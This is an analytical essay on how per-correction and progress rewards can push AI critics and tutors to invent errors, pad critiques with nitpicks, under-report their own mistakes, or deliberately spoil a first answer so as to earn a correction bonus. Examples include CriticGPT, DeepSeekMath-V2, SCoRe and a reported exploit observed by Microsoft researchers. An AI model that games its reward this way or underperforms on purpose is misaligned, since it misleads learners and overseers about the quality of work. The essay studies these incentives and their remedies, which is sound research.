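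Leaving an error alone can benefit the program even more, because it saves effort. Suppose the player will make the same blunder in one game out of four until somebody teaches him the ending properly. Over the next twenty games, a program that only flags the blunder can expect about five more points. If it teaches him the ending, it does extra work and loses those points. An inspector would also struggle to prove that the program had held anything back, since even good teaching often fails.

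How much the later points matter depends on how the developer trains the program. In reinforcement learning, developers often multiply a future reward by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9 per game, the five points are worth only about two today. If γ is 0, the program gains nothing from mistakes in later games, but it could still set a trap in the present game.

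### The bicycle that rode in circles

These incentives all arise because the scheme rewards fixing errors and doesn't penalize causing them. Someone who causes an error and then fixes it gains the reward, less the effort, without improving anything, and he can do it again. The cleaning robot imagined by Amodei and colleagues does this by making messes to clean up. A progress bonus, which rewards a language model for improving on its first answer, has the same weakness if the model loses nothing by giving a bad first answer.

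Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) give a real example from training in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They trained a program to balance a bicycle and then drive it to a goal. Like the NetHack programs, it would have succeeded too rarely to learn from success alone, so they gave it smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. It drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward on the half of each circle that approached the goal and losing nothing on the other half.

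Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a simplified version with numbers. The bicycle loses one point per step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To encourage progress, the designer adds three points for each step in the right direction. A step forward now earns two points and a step back loses one, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back. If the ride has no time limit and later points count in full, the bicycle can earn more than 100 points without ever reaching the goal.

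The bicycle is closer to a tutor's induced error than the StarCraft programs are, because it undid its own progress, while they waited for their enemies' shields to recover. But it didn't have to learn this separately, since a bicycle that turns steadily circles back anyway. A tutor would usually need more planning to undo a learner's progress.

### Charging for damage

The remedy is to take away as much for a step back as a step forward earns. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave this idea its general form. They start with a potential function Φ (phi), which gives every situation a fixed score. When the program moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives

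F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, this is simply the change in the score.

The tutor's score could be the number of weaknesses in the player's game, counted as a negative number, so a player with three weaknesses gives a score of −3. The tutor gains a point for curing a weakness and loses a point for causing a new one. Inventing an error earns nothing, because a false report doesn't cure any weakness, and if the player believes it and starts to play worse, the tutor loses points.

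It is easy to check that a cycle can't pay. Suppose the player's game goes from situation A to B, then to C, and back to A. With γ = 1, the rewards add up to

(Φ(B) − Φ(A)) + (Φ(C) − Φ(B)) + (Φ(A) − Φ(C)) = 0

because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The same happens in a cycle of any length. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares the potential to a landscape, in which the reward for each step is the change in height. A walker who returns to his starting point has gained no height, whatever route he took. In Klassen's example, a step back now costs an extra three points, so going forward and back costs two points overall, as it did before the designer added any encouragement.

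#### What the theorem guarantees

Ng and colleagues proved that adding a potential-based reward to an existing reward doesn't change which strategies are optimal, because the addition lowers the long-run value of every action available in situation s by the same amount, Φ(s). Klassen notes that near-optimal strategies also remain near-optimal, which matters in practice because training seldom finds a perfect strategy.

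They also proved that any added reward that depends on moves between situations but doesn't have this form will make a worse strategy look best in some environment. It may still be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer would need to know more about that environment to be sure.

The theorem covers rewards added to an existing reward, so it doesn't fix a bad one. If a developer adds a potential-based reward but keeps the per-correction reward, the incentive to cause errors is just as strong as before. To remove that incentive, the developer has to replace the per-correction reward.

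#### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to a Markov decision process, a standard model in which what happens next depends only on the current situation and the chosen action. For a tutor, the situation must therefore include everything about the learner that affects what he does next, such as his misunderstandings and habits. When γ = 1, the theorem also assumes that every strategy eventually reaches a final state with no more reward available. A course of lessons that ends would meet this condition.

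The score, or potential, at the end of an episode can change which outcome a program chooses. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) added up the potential-based rewards over a whole episode. With γ = 1, everything in between cancels, leaving the final potential minus the starting potential. In his example, a program can finish in one place with a reward of 100 or in another with no reward. The potential is 10 at the first and 1,000 at the second, so the program chooses the second for all but small values of γ. Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends.

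That solution works if the program also has a reward for doing its real job. With it, a tutor who had no other reward would receive the same total whatever he did, so he would have no reason to teach. The developer can instead leave the final score as it is, so that the tutor earns the difference between the player's score at the end of the course and his score at the start. This is close to what the player wants, as long as the tutor can't influence the starting score. If the tutor runs the entrance test, he can gain by making the player look worse than he is. Similarly, a model that earns a progress bonus can gain by writing a worse first attempt, if it writes that attempt itself.

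The learner also has aims of his own. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) point out that the original guarantee is for a single agent. Grześ reports that they extended it to games with several agents, each of which may have its own potential. In such games, potential-based rewards don't change the Nash equilibria, the situations in which no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. This helps if both tutor and learner are programs trained to maximise a reward. A human learner may be tired or trust his tutor too much, so the result for games is of little use in his case. The developer can instead treat him as part of the tutor's environment, but then needs a good account of how he responds.

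Even if all these assumptions hold, the tutor is penalized only for damage that lowers the score. If the score measures how well the player handles endings, the tutor can ruin his openings without penalty. No one can observe the player's weaknesses directly, so in practice the score must come from tests or from his games. A tutor could raise such a score by coaching him for the test, much as Osei's robot got a clean reading from its sensor by covering the dirt with a rug.

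## Critics that report false or trivial errors

In June 2024 OpenAI described CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that it had trained to find bugs in ChatGPT's code. OpenAI trained it on people's ratings of whole critiques, which made it more careful. It then chose among CriticGPT's critiques with a formula that added a bonus for every passage criticised. The bonus favoured longer critiques, which caught more bugs but also contained more false and trivial complaints.

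### How OpenAI trained and tested CriticGPT

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward in training. If the people rating the answers overlook a bug, the training rewards buggy code. To help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic that reads a question and ChatGPT's answer, quotes passages from the answer, and comments on what is wrong with each.

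The researchers needed code with known faults. For most of the data, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had found it in a review. The contractors tried to insert bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. A second set contained bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself and an earlier rater had noticed. These natural bugs were usually less serious and easier for people to spot.

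Contractors then compared four critiques of the same code without knowing where each came from. They judged on a scale from 1 to 7 whether each critique caught the known bug, missed any other serious problem, contained any nitpicks, and contained any invented bugs. They also gave each critique an overall rating, and were told to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques that avoided nitpicks. The reward model learned to predict the overall rating, and CriticGPT was trained to write critiques with a high predicted rating. Adding a false or trivial comment could therefore lower the reward, which can't happen when a critic is rewarded per correction.

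On natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of comparisons, and to human critiques in 63% as well. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) attributes the preference over ChatGPT partly to fewer nitpicks and fewer invented problems. The human critics were experienced contractors who spent about fifty minutes on each review, but they caught far fewer inserted bugs than either model.

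Human critiques contained far fewer false and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, and ChatGPT's contained the most. McAleese and colleagues describe CriticGPT's rate as "still quite high". Contractors who started from a CriticGPT draft produced critiques with fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's own, but more than those of people working alone. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, so they were partly checking CriticGPT's work.

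In another experiment, OpenAI ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which weren't about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a reviewer reexamined the answer with the help of the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating. CriticGPT was quite good at finding answers worth a second look, even though reviewers found nothing that serious in about three-quarters of the answers it flagged. Its critiques of those answers probably included real but modest faults as well as nitpicks and invented problems. The 24% may also be a little too high, because OpenAI found that raters sometimes made mistakes after reading about an invented problem.

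During training, CriticGPT also learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, presumably because reporting them seldom raised its rating. On natural bugs, its comments were more precise than ChatGPT's but less comprehensive. However, ChatGPT had received much more training, and CriticGPT beat a more comparable version of it on both precision and recall.

### A bonus for every highlighted passage

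McAleese and colleagues added a search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search, to recover some of the missed bugs. It generates several critiques of the same answer and picks one.

The procedure starts by inserting the marker that opens a quotation, so that CriticGPT has to quote some passage and criticise it. It generates four versions and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then inserts the marker again, so that each of the two must criticise a further passage, and generates four continuations of each. After four rounds there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques of different lengths. The procedure picks the one with the highest value of

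reward model's score + m × number of highlighted passages

where m is a number that the developers choose. This is an explicit reward per flag. It makes no difference to the bonus whether the comment on a passage is true or important, or whether it repeats the previous comment in other words. Only the reward model's score holds these faults in check.

Suppose the reward model gives a score of 1.0 to a critique that highlights two passages and 0.4 to one that highlights five. With m = 0.1 per highlight, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the shorter critique wins. With m = 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, so the longer one wins. An extra highlight raises the total if it lowers the reward model's score by less than m.

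The researchers tried four values of m, which gave averages of about two, three, four and five highlighted passages. As m rose, the critiques became more comprehensive but worse at avoiding invented bugs and nitpicks. The standard version of CriticGPT used the setting that averaged about four passages. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT, because to find out they would have had to repeat all the rating collection for each one.

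Some of this trade-off arises because contractors recorded whether a critique contained *at least one* invented bug or nitpick. A longer critique can therefore look worse even if its individual comments are just as reliable. If each comment has an independent 20% chance of being false, a critique with two comments has a 36% chance of containing a false one, and a critique with five has a 67% chance. But the individual comments probably get worse too, since the search makes CriticGPT criticise passages it would otherwise have left alone.

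The bonus only affected the choice among finished critiques, and CriticGPT did not learn from it, so the experiment can't show what a critic would do if training rewarded it for each highlight. Such a critic could learn to write comments that add to the count without lowering the predicted rating much, for example by spreading one fault over three quotations. The search can select such a critique only if CriticGPT happens to produce one, whereas training would make them more common. The developers could undo the effect of the search by lowering m, but they would have to retrain a critic that had learned to write this way.

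### The right verdict for the wrong reason

A developer can reward the critic for its overall verdict instead of the number of faults it flags. This works well when someone knows the right verdict, but it leaves the reported faults unchecked. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, noticed this problem while training a model at DeepSeek to check mathematical proofs.

Their verifier reads a proof, lists any faults, and gives a score of 1 if the proof is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Mathematicians had scored the same proofs. If the verifier's output had the required format, its reward was

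1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

so it earned the full reward when the two scores matched.

Suppose a proof has a fatal gap in its last step. One verifier finds the gap and gives the proof 0. Another misses the gap, wrongly claims that the second step is false, and also gives the proof 0. Both earn the full reward, although the second verifier's report would lead the proof's author to repair a sound step. A verifier that invents a serious fault in a sound proof and scores it accordingly will lose reward, so the loophole concerns flawed proofs, where the verifier only has to detect that something is wrong.

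To close this loophole, Shao and colleagues used meta-verification, a second check on whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Experts graded a sample of the verifier's reports, and the researchers used these grades to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to grade reports. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, which lies between 0 and 1. The verifier now earns nothing for a right score with worthless reasons or for fluent reasons with a completely wrong score.

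The average grade of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier that gave these grades also supplied the reward, so some increase was almost certain, even if the verifier had merely learned to satisfy the meta-verifier. The starting grade of 0.85 suggests that most reports were already fairly good when only the score earned a reward, so the verifier had not come close to fully exploiting the loophole.

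#### Better evidence from 2026

In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models reach the right verdict on a proof without adequate reasons. They had experts judge 888 proofs that language models had written for university-level problems and explain where each proof went wrong. They then asked eleven models to check the proofs and scored each model twice, first on the verdict alone and then also on whether its reasons agreed with the experts'.

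GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73% of the invalid proofs but gave adequate reasons for rejecting only 55%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections had faulty or incomplete explanations. Across all the models, requiring adequate reasons lowered the share of invalid proofs rejected by an average of 12 points. Some of the inadequate explanations may have been incomplete rather than invented, so the drop is an upper limit on how many correct rejections relied on invented faults. Kong and colleagues could check the reasons more reliably than Shao and colleagues had, because Kong's meta-verifier compared each report with an expert's analysis of the same proof. It agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time.

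They also trained a verifier of their own, starting from a smaller model, and added one improvement at a time. They tested each version's verdicts on 94 proofs that they had kept out of the training:

| Version of the verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Rewarded for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Rewarded for the verdict and the reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |
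| With more difficult proofs added | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| With repaired, correct proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Accepting a proof only if eight checks all pass it | 79.4% | 85.0% |

The second and third rows compare the two rewards. Rewarding the verifier's reasons as well as its verdicts raised the share of invalid proofs it rejected by about five points, without reducing its accuracy on valid ones. The test compared its verdicts with those of experts, so high marks from the meta-verifier wouldn't have been enough to score well. But the test was so small that five points amount to fewer than five proofs.

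The mix of training examples mattered more than the reward. Most of the difficult proofs were wrong, and after training on them the verifier accepted only 57% of valid proofs. The researchers then had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, and added about 1,200 of the repaired proofs to the training data as examples of correct work, which raised acceptance of valid proofs to 81%. *Critique to Verify* had found the same problem and fixed it in much the same way.

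*OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies meta-verification to images. Its verifier must explain every negative verdict, and a separate model judges whether the explanation identifies a genuine problem in the picture. *CAPE* (2025) uses meta-verification as a filter that passes on only the faults it rates above a threshold. The paper claims that this reduces the rate at which verifiers invent faults from 19% to 4%, but it gives the figures in a single line without describing the test beside them, so they are weak evidence.

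Shao and colleagues argue that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one. This is plausible, since the meta-verifier only has to examine the step that the verifier reported, while the verifier has to examine every step. But for the same reason, meta-verification does little about errors that the verifier doesn't report. If the verifier reports no faults, the meta-verifier has nothing to reject, and only the reward for the right score gives the verifier an incentive to report them.

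### Critics that miss most errors

Many models report too few errors. When Shao and colleagues asked their proof-writing model to assess its own proofs, it tended to rate them correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore based 0.76 of the reward on the proof's score and 0.24 on the accuracy of the self-assessment. A worthless proof earned up to 0.24 if the model explained what was wrong with it, and nothing if the model called it correct. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earned 1, so the model still received more reward for avoiding a mistake than for admitting one.

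*Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case, a small language model trained to solve mathematical problems and comment on each step as it went, marking the step correct or incorrect. After the first stage of training, on about 5,000 examples with comments by GPT-5, the model recognised 98.8% of its correct final answers but only 11.4% of its wrong ones. It called 4% of its answers wrong, when 27% were. A critic like this rarely flags correct work, but a student who relied on it would hear that nearly everything was fine.

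The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the model whenever its verdict on its final answer was right. The model earned the same reward for accepting a correct answer as for rejecting a wrong one, so it was not rewarded simply for flagging errors. After this training, it recognised 89.8% of correct answers but only 42.6% of wrong ones. A version trained without the critique reward recognised 21.2% of wrong answers, so most of the improvement came from the critique reward rather than the extra training, and the reward corrected much of the original bias.

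The model also called far more answers wrong than the version trained without the critique reward, and it was right just as often when it did. By Xu and colleagues' counts, about 74% of the answers that each version called wrong were actually wrong.

The results were weaker for individual steps. Xu and colleagues had no expert labels for these, so they used GPT-5-mini to label them. By those labels, the trained critic found 57% of wrong steps, up from 31% before reinforcement learning. But the share of its flags that were correct fell from 59% to 49%, so about half of the steps it flagged were sound.

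The true share of correct flags may be even lower, because GPT-5-mini may have marked some correct steps as wrong and so confirmed false flags from the critic. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, judged the steps again on one set of problems from an American mathematics competition. It marked only 10% of the steps as wrong, while GPT-5-mini had marked 19%. If Claude was right, only about 27% of the critic's flags on those problems were correct, compared with 48% by GPT-5-mini's judgement.

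The reward can explain why the results differed for answers and steps. The researchers could check the final answer, so a false flag there reduced the model's reward, but nobody checked the flags on earlier steps during training. Xu and colleagues expected the reward for the final verdict to discourage false flags on earlier steps too. It may have done so to some extent, but a model can wrongly criticise step 12 and still judge the final answer correctly. They found no evidence of reward hacking, noting that the model flagged 23% of steps, close to the 19% that were wrong. But a critic can flag about the right number of steps even if many of the steps it flags are correct.

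#### When a reward per flag helps

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) used something close to a per-correction reward to remedy missed errors. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, they trained a model to judge each sentence of an answer to a question from a search engine. People had checked the answers beforehand, and about 87% were correct, so a model that approved everything would seldom be wrong.

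Ma and colleagues measured how well a model identified sentences that people had labelled as wrong, using the F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high. When they rewarded the model for correct judgements alone, its F1 score fell during reinforcement learning. It also fell when they added a reward for judging correctly whether each sentence agreed with its sources. It rose only when they gave the model an extra reward for each wrong sentence it identified and an extra penalty for each one it missed. The gain was small, from 0.338 before reinforcement learning to 0.345, so the study is better evidence that the ordinary rewards did harm than that the extra reward and penalty helped much.

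The extra reward for finding errors lowers the threshold for flagging. If a right judgement earns one point and a wrong one nothing, the model scores best by flagging sentences it thinks are more than 50% likely to contain an error. With an extra point for finding an error and a point lost for missing one, that threshold falls to 25%, and the model flags many more doubtful sentences. This helps if the model was too lenient before.

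The bonus was safer than the chess program's because it depended on labels that people had already made. The model couldn't earn it by flagging a correct sentence, and it couldn't affect how many errors the answers contained. So a reward per flag can correct a critic that reports too little, if someone has already established which flags are right. Developers can do that for a training set, but if they could do it for every piece of work, they wouldn't need a critic.

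### Sound work marked wrong

Some critics err in the other direction and treat harmless imperfections as serious faults. Kong and colleagues examined why GPT-5.5 rejected 95 of the valid proofs in their collection, about a fifth of the total. In 94 cases it had been too strict. It often objected to steps that mathematicians customarily leave out, to equivalent phrasings, or to choices of notation that made no difference. Many of these complaints may have described something real in the proof, such as an omitted step, but they were not reasons to reject it.

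GPT-5.5 was also among the models that rejected the most invalid proofs. The smaller model from which Kong and colleagues built their verifier rejected only 17 valid proofs, but it accepted 251 invalid ones, compared with 112 for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of valid proofs and rejected only 38% of invalid ones. Critics thus vary a good deal in strictness, and a model may rarely object to sound work only because it rarely objects to any work.

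CriticGPT also exaggerated the severity of problems. In one example from McAleese and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote a function meant to open files only inside a particular folder. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that the function's check was insecure, because it only tested whether a file's path began with the folder's name, so files in another folder whose name began with the same letters would pass. But CriticGPT also objected that the function opened files only for reading, although the request had not mentioned writing, and warned of "unintended vulnerabilities". It ended its critique by stating that all the issues had to be fixed. A programmer who trusted the critique would have spent time on the trivial complaint, and one who noticed that it was trivial might have dismissed the valid complaint too.

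Whether strictness is a fault depends on what happens to work that the critic wrongly rejects. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberately very strict panel, built for a system that reached the gold-medal threshold at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Two versions of a model each judged a proof eight times, and the system accepted the proof only if all 16 judgements gave it full marks. The researchers tested the panel on 300 proofs, chosen to include many difficult cases, and used a jury of three other models to decide which proofs were correct. The panel accepted 1% of the incorrect proofs but rejected 81% of the correct ones.

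Unanimity has this effect even when each judge is fairly reliable. If a judge wrongly faults a sound proof one time in ten, and the 16 judgements are independent, at least one will fault it 81% of the time. Real judgements aren't independent, since all of a model's judgements reflect the same strengths and weaknesses, but a few false objections from each judge can still add up. The researchers calculated that if 12 favourable judgements out of 16 were enough, the panel would reject 31% of the correct proofs but accept 25% of the incorrect ones.

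The strict rule was sensible for proof search. A rejected proof stayed in the pool, where the system could revise it or still submit it if nothing better turned up, so a wrong rejection mostly just delayed the search. Accepting an incorrect proof could end the search with a worthless answer. But when a tutor marks a student's correct solution wrong, the student may abandon a sound method or come to distrust her own judgement, and no later stage corrects this. A developer who used such a panel to mark homework would be using a critic designed for a setting where false alarms do little harm.

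Moshkov and colleagues used only some of DeepSeek's methods. Their training data included about 52,000 examples of meta-verification, but they dropped the reward for honest self-assessment and rewarded their proof-writing model only for the quality of its proofs. They relied on the separate panel to find the faults.

### Two tutors and ten needed corrections

Programs that correct language learners' writing are known to over-correct, which means changing text that was already acceptable. For example, a program might change "The film was very good" to "The film was excellent". The new sentence may be better English, but the original contained no mistake, and the learner may wrongly conclude that it did.

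Suppose a learner's essay needs ten corrections. Tutor A makes eight, seven right and one needless. Tutor B makes 20, nine right and 11 needless. A's precision is 7/8, or 88%, and its recall is 7/10, or 70%. B's precision is 9/20, or 45%, and its recall is 9/10, or 90%.

Researchers who test programs that correct grammar commonly combine the two in a measure called F0.5, which gives precision more weight than recall:

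F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

It ranges from 0 to 1. The same formula can be written in terms of counts:

F0.5 = 1.25 × right / (1.25 × right + 0.25 × missed + needless)

A needless correction counts as much against a tutor as four missed errors. Tutor A scores 8.75/10.5, or 0.83, and tutor B scores 11.25/22.5, or 0.50.

| How the tutors are scored | Tutor A | Tutor B |
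|---|---|---|
| One point per correction | 8 | 20 |
| One point per right correction | 7 | 9 |
| One point per right correction, minus one per needless one | 6 | −2 |
| F0.5 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

A per-correction reward gives B two and a half times as much as A. B still earns more in the second row, where an inspector identifies every needless correction and withholds the reward for it, because B found two more errors through its extra attempts and received no penalty for the 11 needless corrections. The developer also has to penalize needless corrections, as with the chess program's false flags.

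A is the better tutor only if needless corrections do enough harm. B scores slightly higher on F2, a related measure that gives recall more weight, at 0.75 to A's 0.73. F2 might be the right measure for checking aircraft wiring, where a missed fault could be disastrous and a false alarm takes only a few minutes to rule out. But a language learner has to read all 20 of B's corrections and has no easy way to tell which nine to believe.

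F0.5 also penalizes splitting one error into several, as long as the scorer matches each needed correction only once. If tutor B reports a single wrong verb in three comments, one counts as right and the other two as needless. Under a per-correction reward, or under the search formula for CriticGPT, all three would add to the total.

Nitpicks are harder to deal with, because the score depends on somebody's list of needed corrections. If the list includes every doubtful comma, a tutor that flags them all will have high precision. Kong and colleagues tried to avoid this by asking their experts to separate errors that invalidate a proof from those that its author could easily repair. In code review, McAleese and colleagues found that their contractors agreed much more often about whether a critique had caught a known bug than about whether it contained a nitpick. A penalty for nitpicks would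 therefore be a less consistent training signal than a reward for catching known bugs.

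## Models that can spoil a first answer in order to correct it

A model that writes an answer and then revises it can add real mistakes, unlike CriticGPT, which examined finished code. A progress bonus for improving on the first answer may give the model an incentive to make that answer worse. This is the closest match among language models to the firefighter who sets fires, because the same model makes the mistakes and corrects them.

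Suppose a model can easily solve a problem, but earns a large bonus whenever its first answer is wrong and its second is right. It can collect the bonus by putting a wrong sign in the first answer and correcting it in the second. A user who sees only the second answer loses little as long as the correction works. If the correction fails one time in ten, the user sometimes gets a wrong answer to a problem the model could have solved. Anyone who relies on the first answer gets a wrong answer every time the model does this.

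### How SCoRe rewards improvement

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) describes SCoRe, a method that Google DeepMind used to train two Gemini models to answer each problem twice. Between attempts, the model is told that its solution might contain an error and that it should correct any it finds. It receives the same message whether the first answer is right or wrong, so it has to decide whether the answer needs correcting.

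Without this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems from the MATH collection on its first attempt, but only 41.4% on its second. It corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of the problems and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 15.8%.

Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't teach the model to correct itself either. When the researchers rewarded it for right second answers, both answers improved together and the model soon stopped changing its first answer. It could earn the full reward by getting the first answer right and repeating it. Kumar and colleagues therefore tried to reward correction more than repetition, but this could also reward the model for giving a bad first answer and then fixing it.

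SCoRe has two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward for a right second answer and pays a penalty if its first answers drift away from those of the original model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities for different answers have moved. In the second stage, the model earns a reward for each right answer, with only a light KL penalty, and the second attempt also earns a progress bonus. If r1 is 1 when the first answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, and r2 is the same for the second answer, the bonus is α(r2 − r1). Kumar and colleagues set α to 10. The total for the two attempts is

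r1 + r2 + α(r2 − r1)

which gives these results:

| First answer | Second answer | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | −9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |

A model that spoiled its first answer and then corrected it would total 11 points instead of 2. If it recovers with probability s, spoiling totals 11s points on average, which is more than 2 whenever s is above 2/11, or about 18%.

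The bonus subtracts ten points when the model replaces a right answer with a wrong one, but it doesn't penalize a wrong first answer. It resembles a potential-based reward applied only after the first answer.

### Which attempt receives the bonus

These totals create an incentive to spoil the first answer only if training credits that answer with later rewards. SCoRe doesn't do this, because Kumar and colleagues used only the immediate reward for each attempt, which they explain in an appendix is equivalent to a discount factor of 0. When training adjusts how the model writes first answers, a right one therefore counts for 1 and a wrong one for 0, so spoiling the answer loses a point. The bonus affects only how the model writes second answers, after the first is fixed. A right second answer is worth 11 points more than a wrong one, whatever the first answer was.

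Someone reimplementing SCoRe could easily miss this detail, and the published results suggest that it can matter. On the HumanEval programming test, the trained Gemini 1.0 Pro corrected about 32% of its wrong first programs and broke about 6% of its right ones. If each first program had received credit for the whole total, a wrong one would have earned about 3.5 points on average and a right one about 1.4. Training could then have favoured wrong first programs even if the model never spoiled one deliberately. On MATH, the trained model corrected only 14.5% of its wrong answers, and right first answers would still have averaged slightly more, about 1.7 points to 1.6. These averages are rough, because the model's right and wrong answers came from different problems.

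Kumar and colleagues tried one version in which later rewards counted towards the first attempt, with a discount factor of 0.8 and α reduced to 1. The model again learned to leave its answers unchanged. However, with these settings, spoiling a right answer would have earned less reward than keeping it. Keeping a right answer would have been worth 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 to the first attempt, and correcting a wrong one would have been worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. With α at 10, the correction would have been worth 0.8 × 11 = 8.8, but they don't report a run with that α and a discount factor of 0.8.

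#### SCoRe's first answers

With SCoRe, accuracy on MATH rose from 52.6% to 60.0% at the first attempt and from 41.4% to 64.4% at the second. Accuracy could rise overall even if the model spoiled some first answers, so a comparison with a version of SCoRe that left out the bonus is more informative. That version also got 60.0% right at the first attempt, but only 62.6% at the second. The bonus therefore seems to have improved second answers without lowering accuracy at the first attempt.

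On HumanEval, first-attempt accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, while second-attempt accuracy rose from 56.7% to 64.6%. Chance is enough to explain the first-attempt drop, which amounts to two of the test's 164 problems. Spoiling could also produce this pattern, but SCoRe gave the model no reward for getting those problems wrong.

### An exploit seen in training

Abbasloo and Cheng of Microsoft Research report in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) that a model learned to spoil its answers. They were trying to solve a different problem, the tendency of language models to abandon right answers when someone argues against them.

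In a method called self-disagreement, a model first answers a question. The same model then starts afresh with instructions to argue against that answer, even if it appears correct. It then returns to its first role, judges whether the answer proposed in the objection is correct, and gives a final answer. Training changes how the model answers and judges, but not how it writes objections.

The model earns one point for a correct first answer and 0.4 for a correct ruling on the objection. A correct final answer earns another point, or two points if the first answer and the objection were both wrong, because the model then had to find the right answer itself. The model loses half a point if it gives up a correct answer for a wrong one, or if it rejects a correct objection and ends up wrong. If any answer or ruling is in an unreadable format, the whole reward becomes −0.75, so the model can't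 gain by misformatting its first answer.

With these weights, the most that each outcome can earn is:

| First answer | Objection | Final answer | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right or wrong | Right | 2.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 2.4 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 1.4 |
| Right | Right or wrong | Wrong | 0.9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0.4 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | −0.1 |

Unlike SCoRe, this method trains the first and final answers as a single sequence, so the first answer receives credit for what follows. The reward weights therefore have to remove the incentive to spoil it, and they barely do. A spoiled first answer can at best earn as many points as a right one, and only if the objection is also wrong. During training, objections to wrong first answers proposed the right answer 38% of the time. At that rate, even a model that spoiled its first answer and always recovered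 would average about 2.0 points, compared with 2.4 for being right throughout.

Abbasloo and Cheng describe the exploit as degrading the first answer so that there is always something to correct. They write that it "is real and has been observed in this codebase," but they give no figures with this statement and don't identify the run. A model gains nothing by spoiling its first answer under their published reward, so the one they observed was probably trained with a different reward. Their account is credible because they were describing a fault in their own work and added checks for it, but it doesn't establish how often the model spoiled its first answers or how reliably it corrected them.

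#### A reward that should have encouraged spoiling

Another of their experiments comes close to testing the exploit, although they ran it to compare rewards. A right first answer earned only half a point, and the model earned an extra 0.3 for a correction it made itself. The model could then earn up to 2.7 points for correcting a wrong first answer, compared with up to 1.9 for keeping a right one.

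The model nevertheless got 70.6% of its first answers right, within the range of 68% to 71% for the six other versions. This is weak evidence that such an incentive is harmless, because it comes from one training run and a test of 327 questions.

The choice of training questions may also have kept the model from learning to spoil its first answers. Abbasloo and Cheng kept only questions that the original model answered correctly between 5% and 60% of the time. This excluded questions that the model nearly always gets right, where spoiling is safest because it can reliably recover. On harder questions, a model that gives a wrong first answer may be unable to find the right one later. In separate tests of the main version, when both the first answer and the objection were wrong, the model ended with the right answer only about 4% of the time. It would therefore have had few chances to learn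 that a wrong first answer could increase its reward.

#### Checks on the first answer

The main check was whether training made first answers worse. Before training, Qwen3-8B, a small language model, got 53.3% of its first answers right on average across nine tests. After self-disagreement training it got 55.6%, while versions trained in other ways got between 54.1% and 55.3%. For a second model, Gemma-2 9B, the figure rose from 27.0% to 36.9%, and the other methods gave between 32.9% and 37.1%. The prompt for the first answer was an ordinary question that didn't mention a later objection, so a general habit of spoiling first answers should have lowered these scores. The model could still have spoiled a few answers without lowering its average if it improved on others.

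Abbasloo and Cheng dealt with this possibility better in a second check. They gave every version the original model's first answers and objections written by outside models, so no version could benefit from having written a bad first answer. The models trained by self-disagreement still scored 6.2 to 14.1 points higher on their final answers than the original models. Their improvement must therefore come largely from better decisions about objections.

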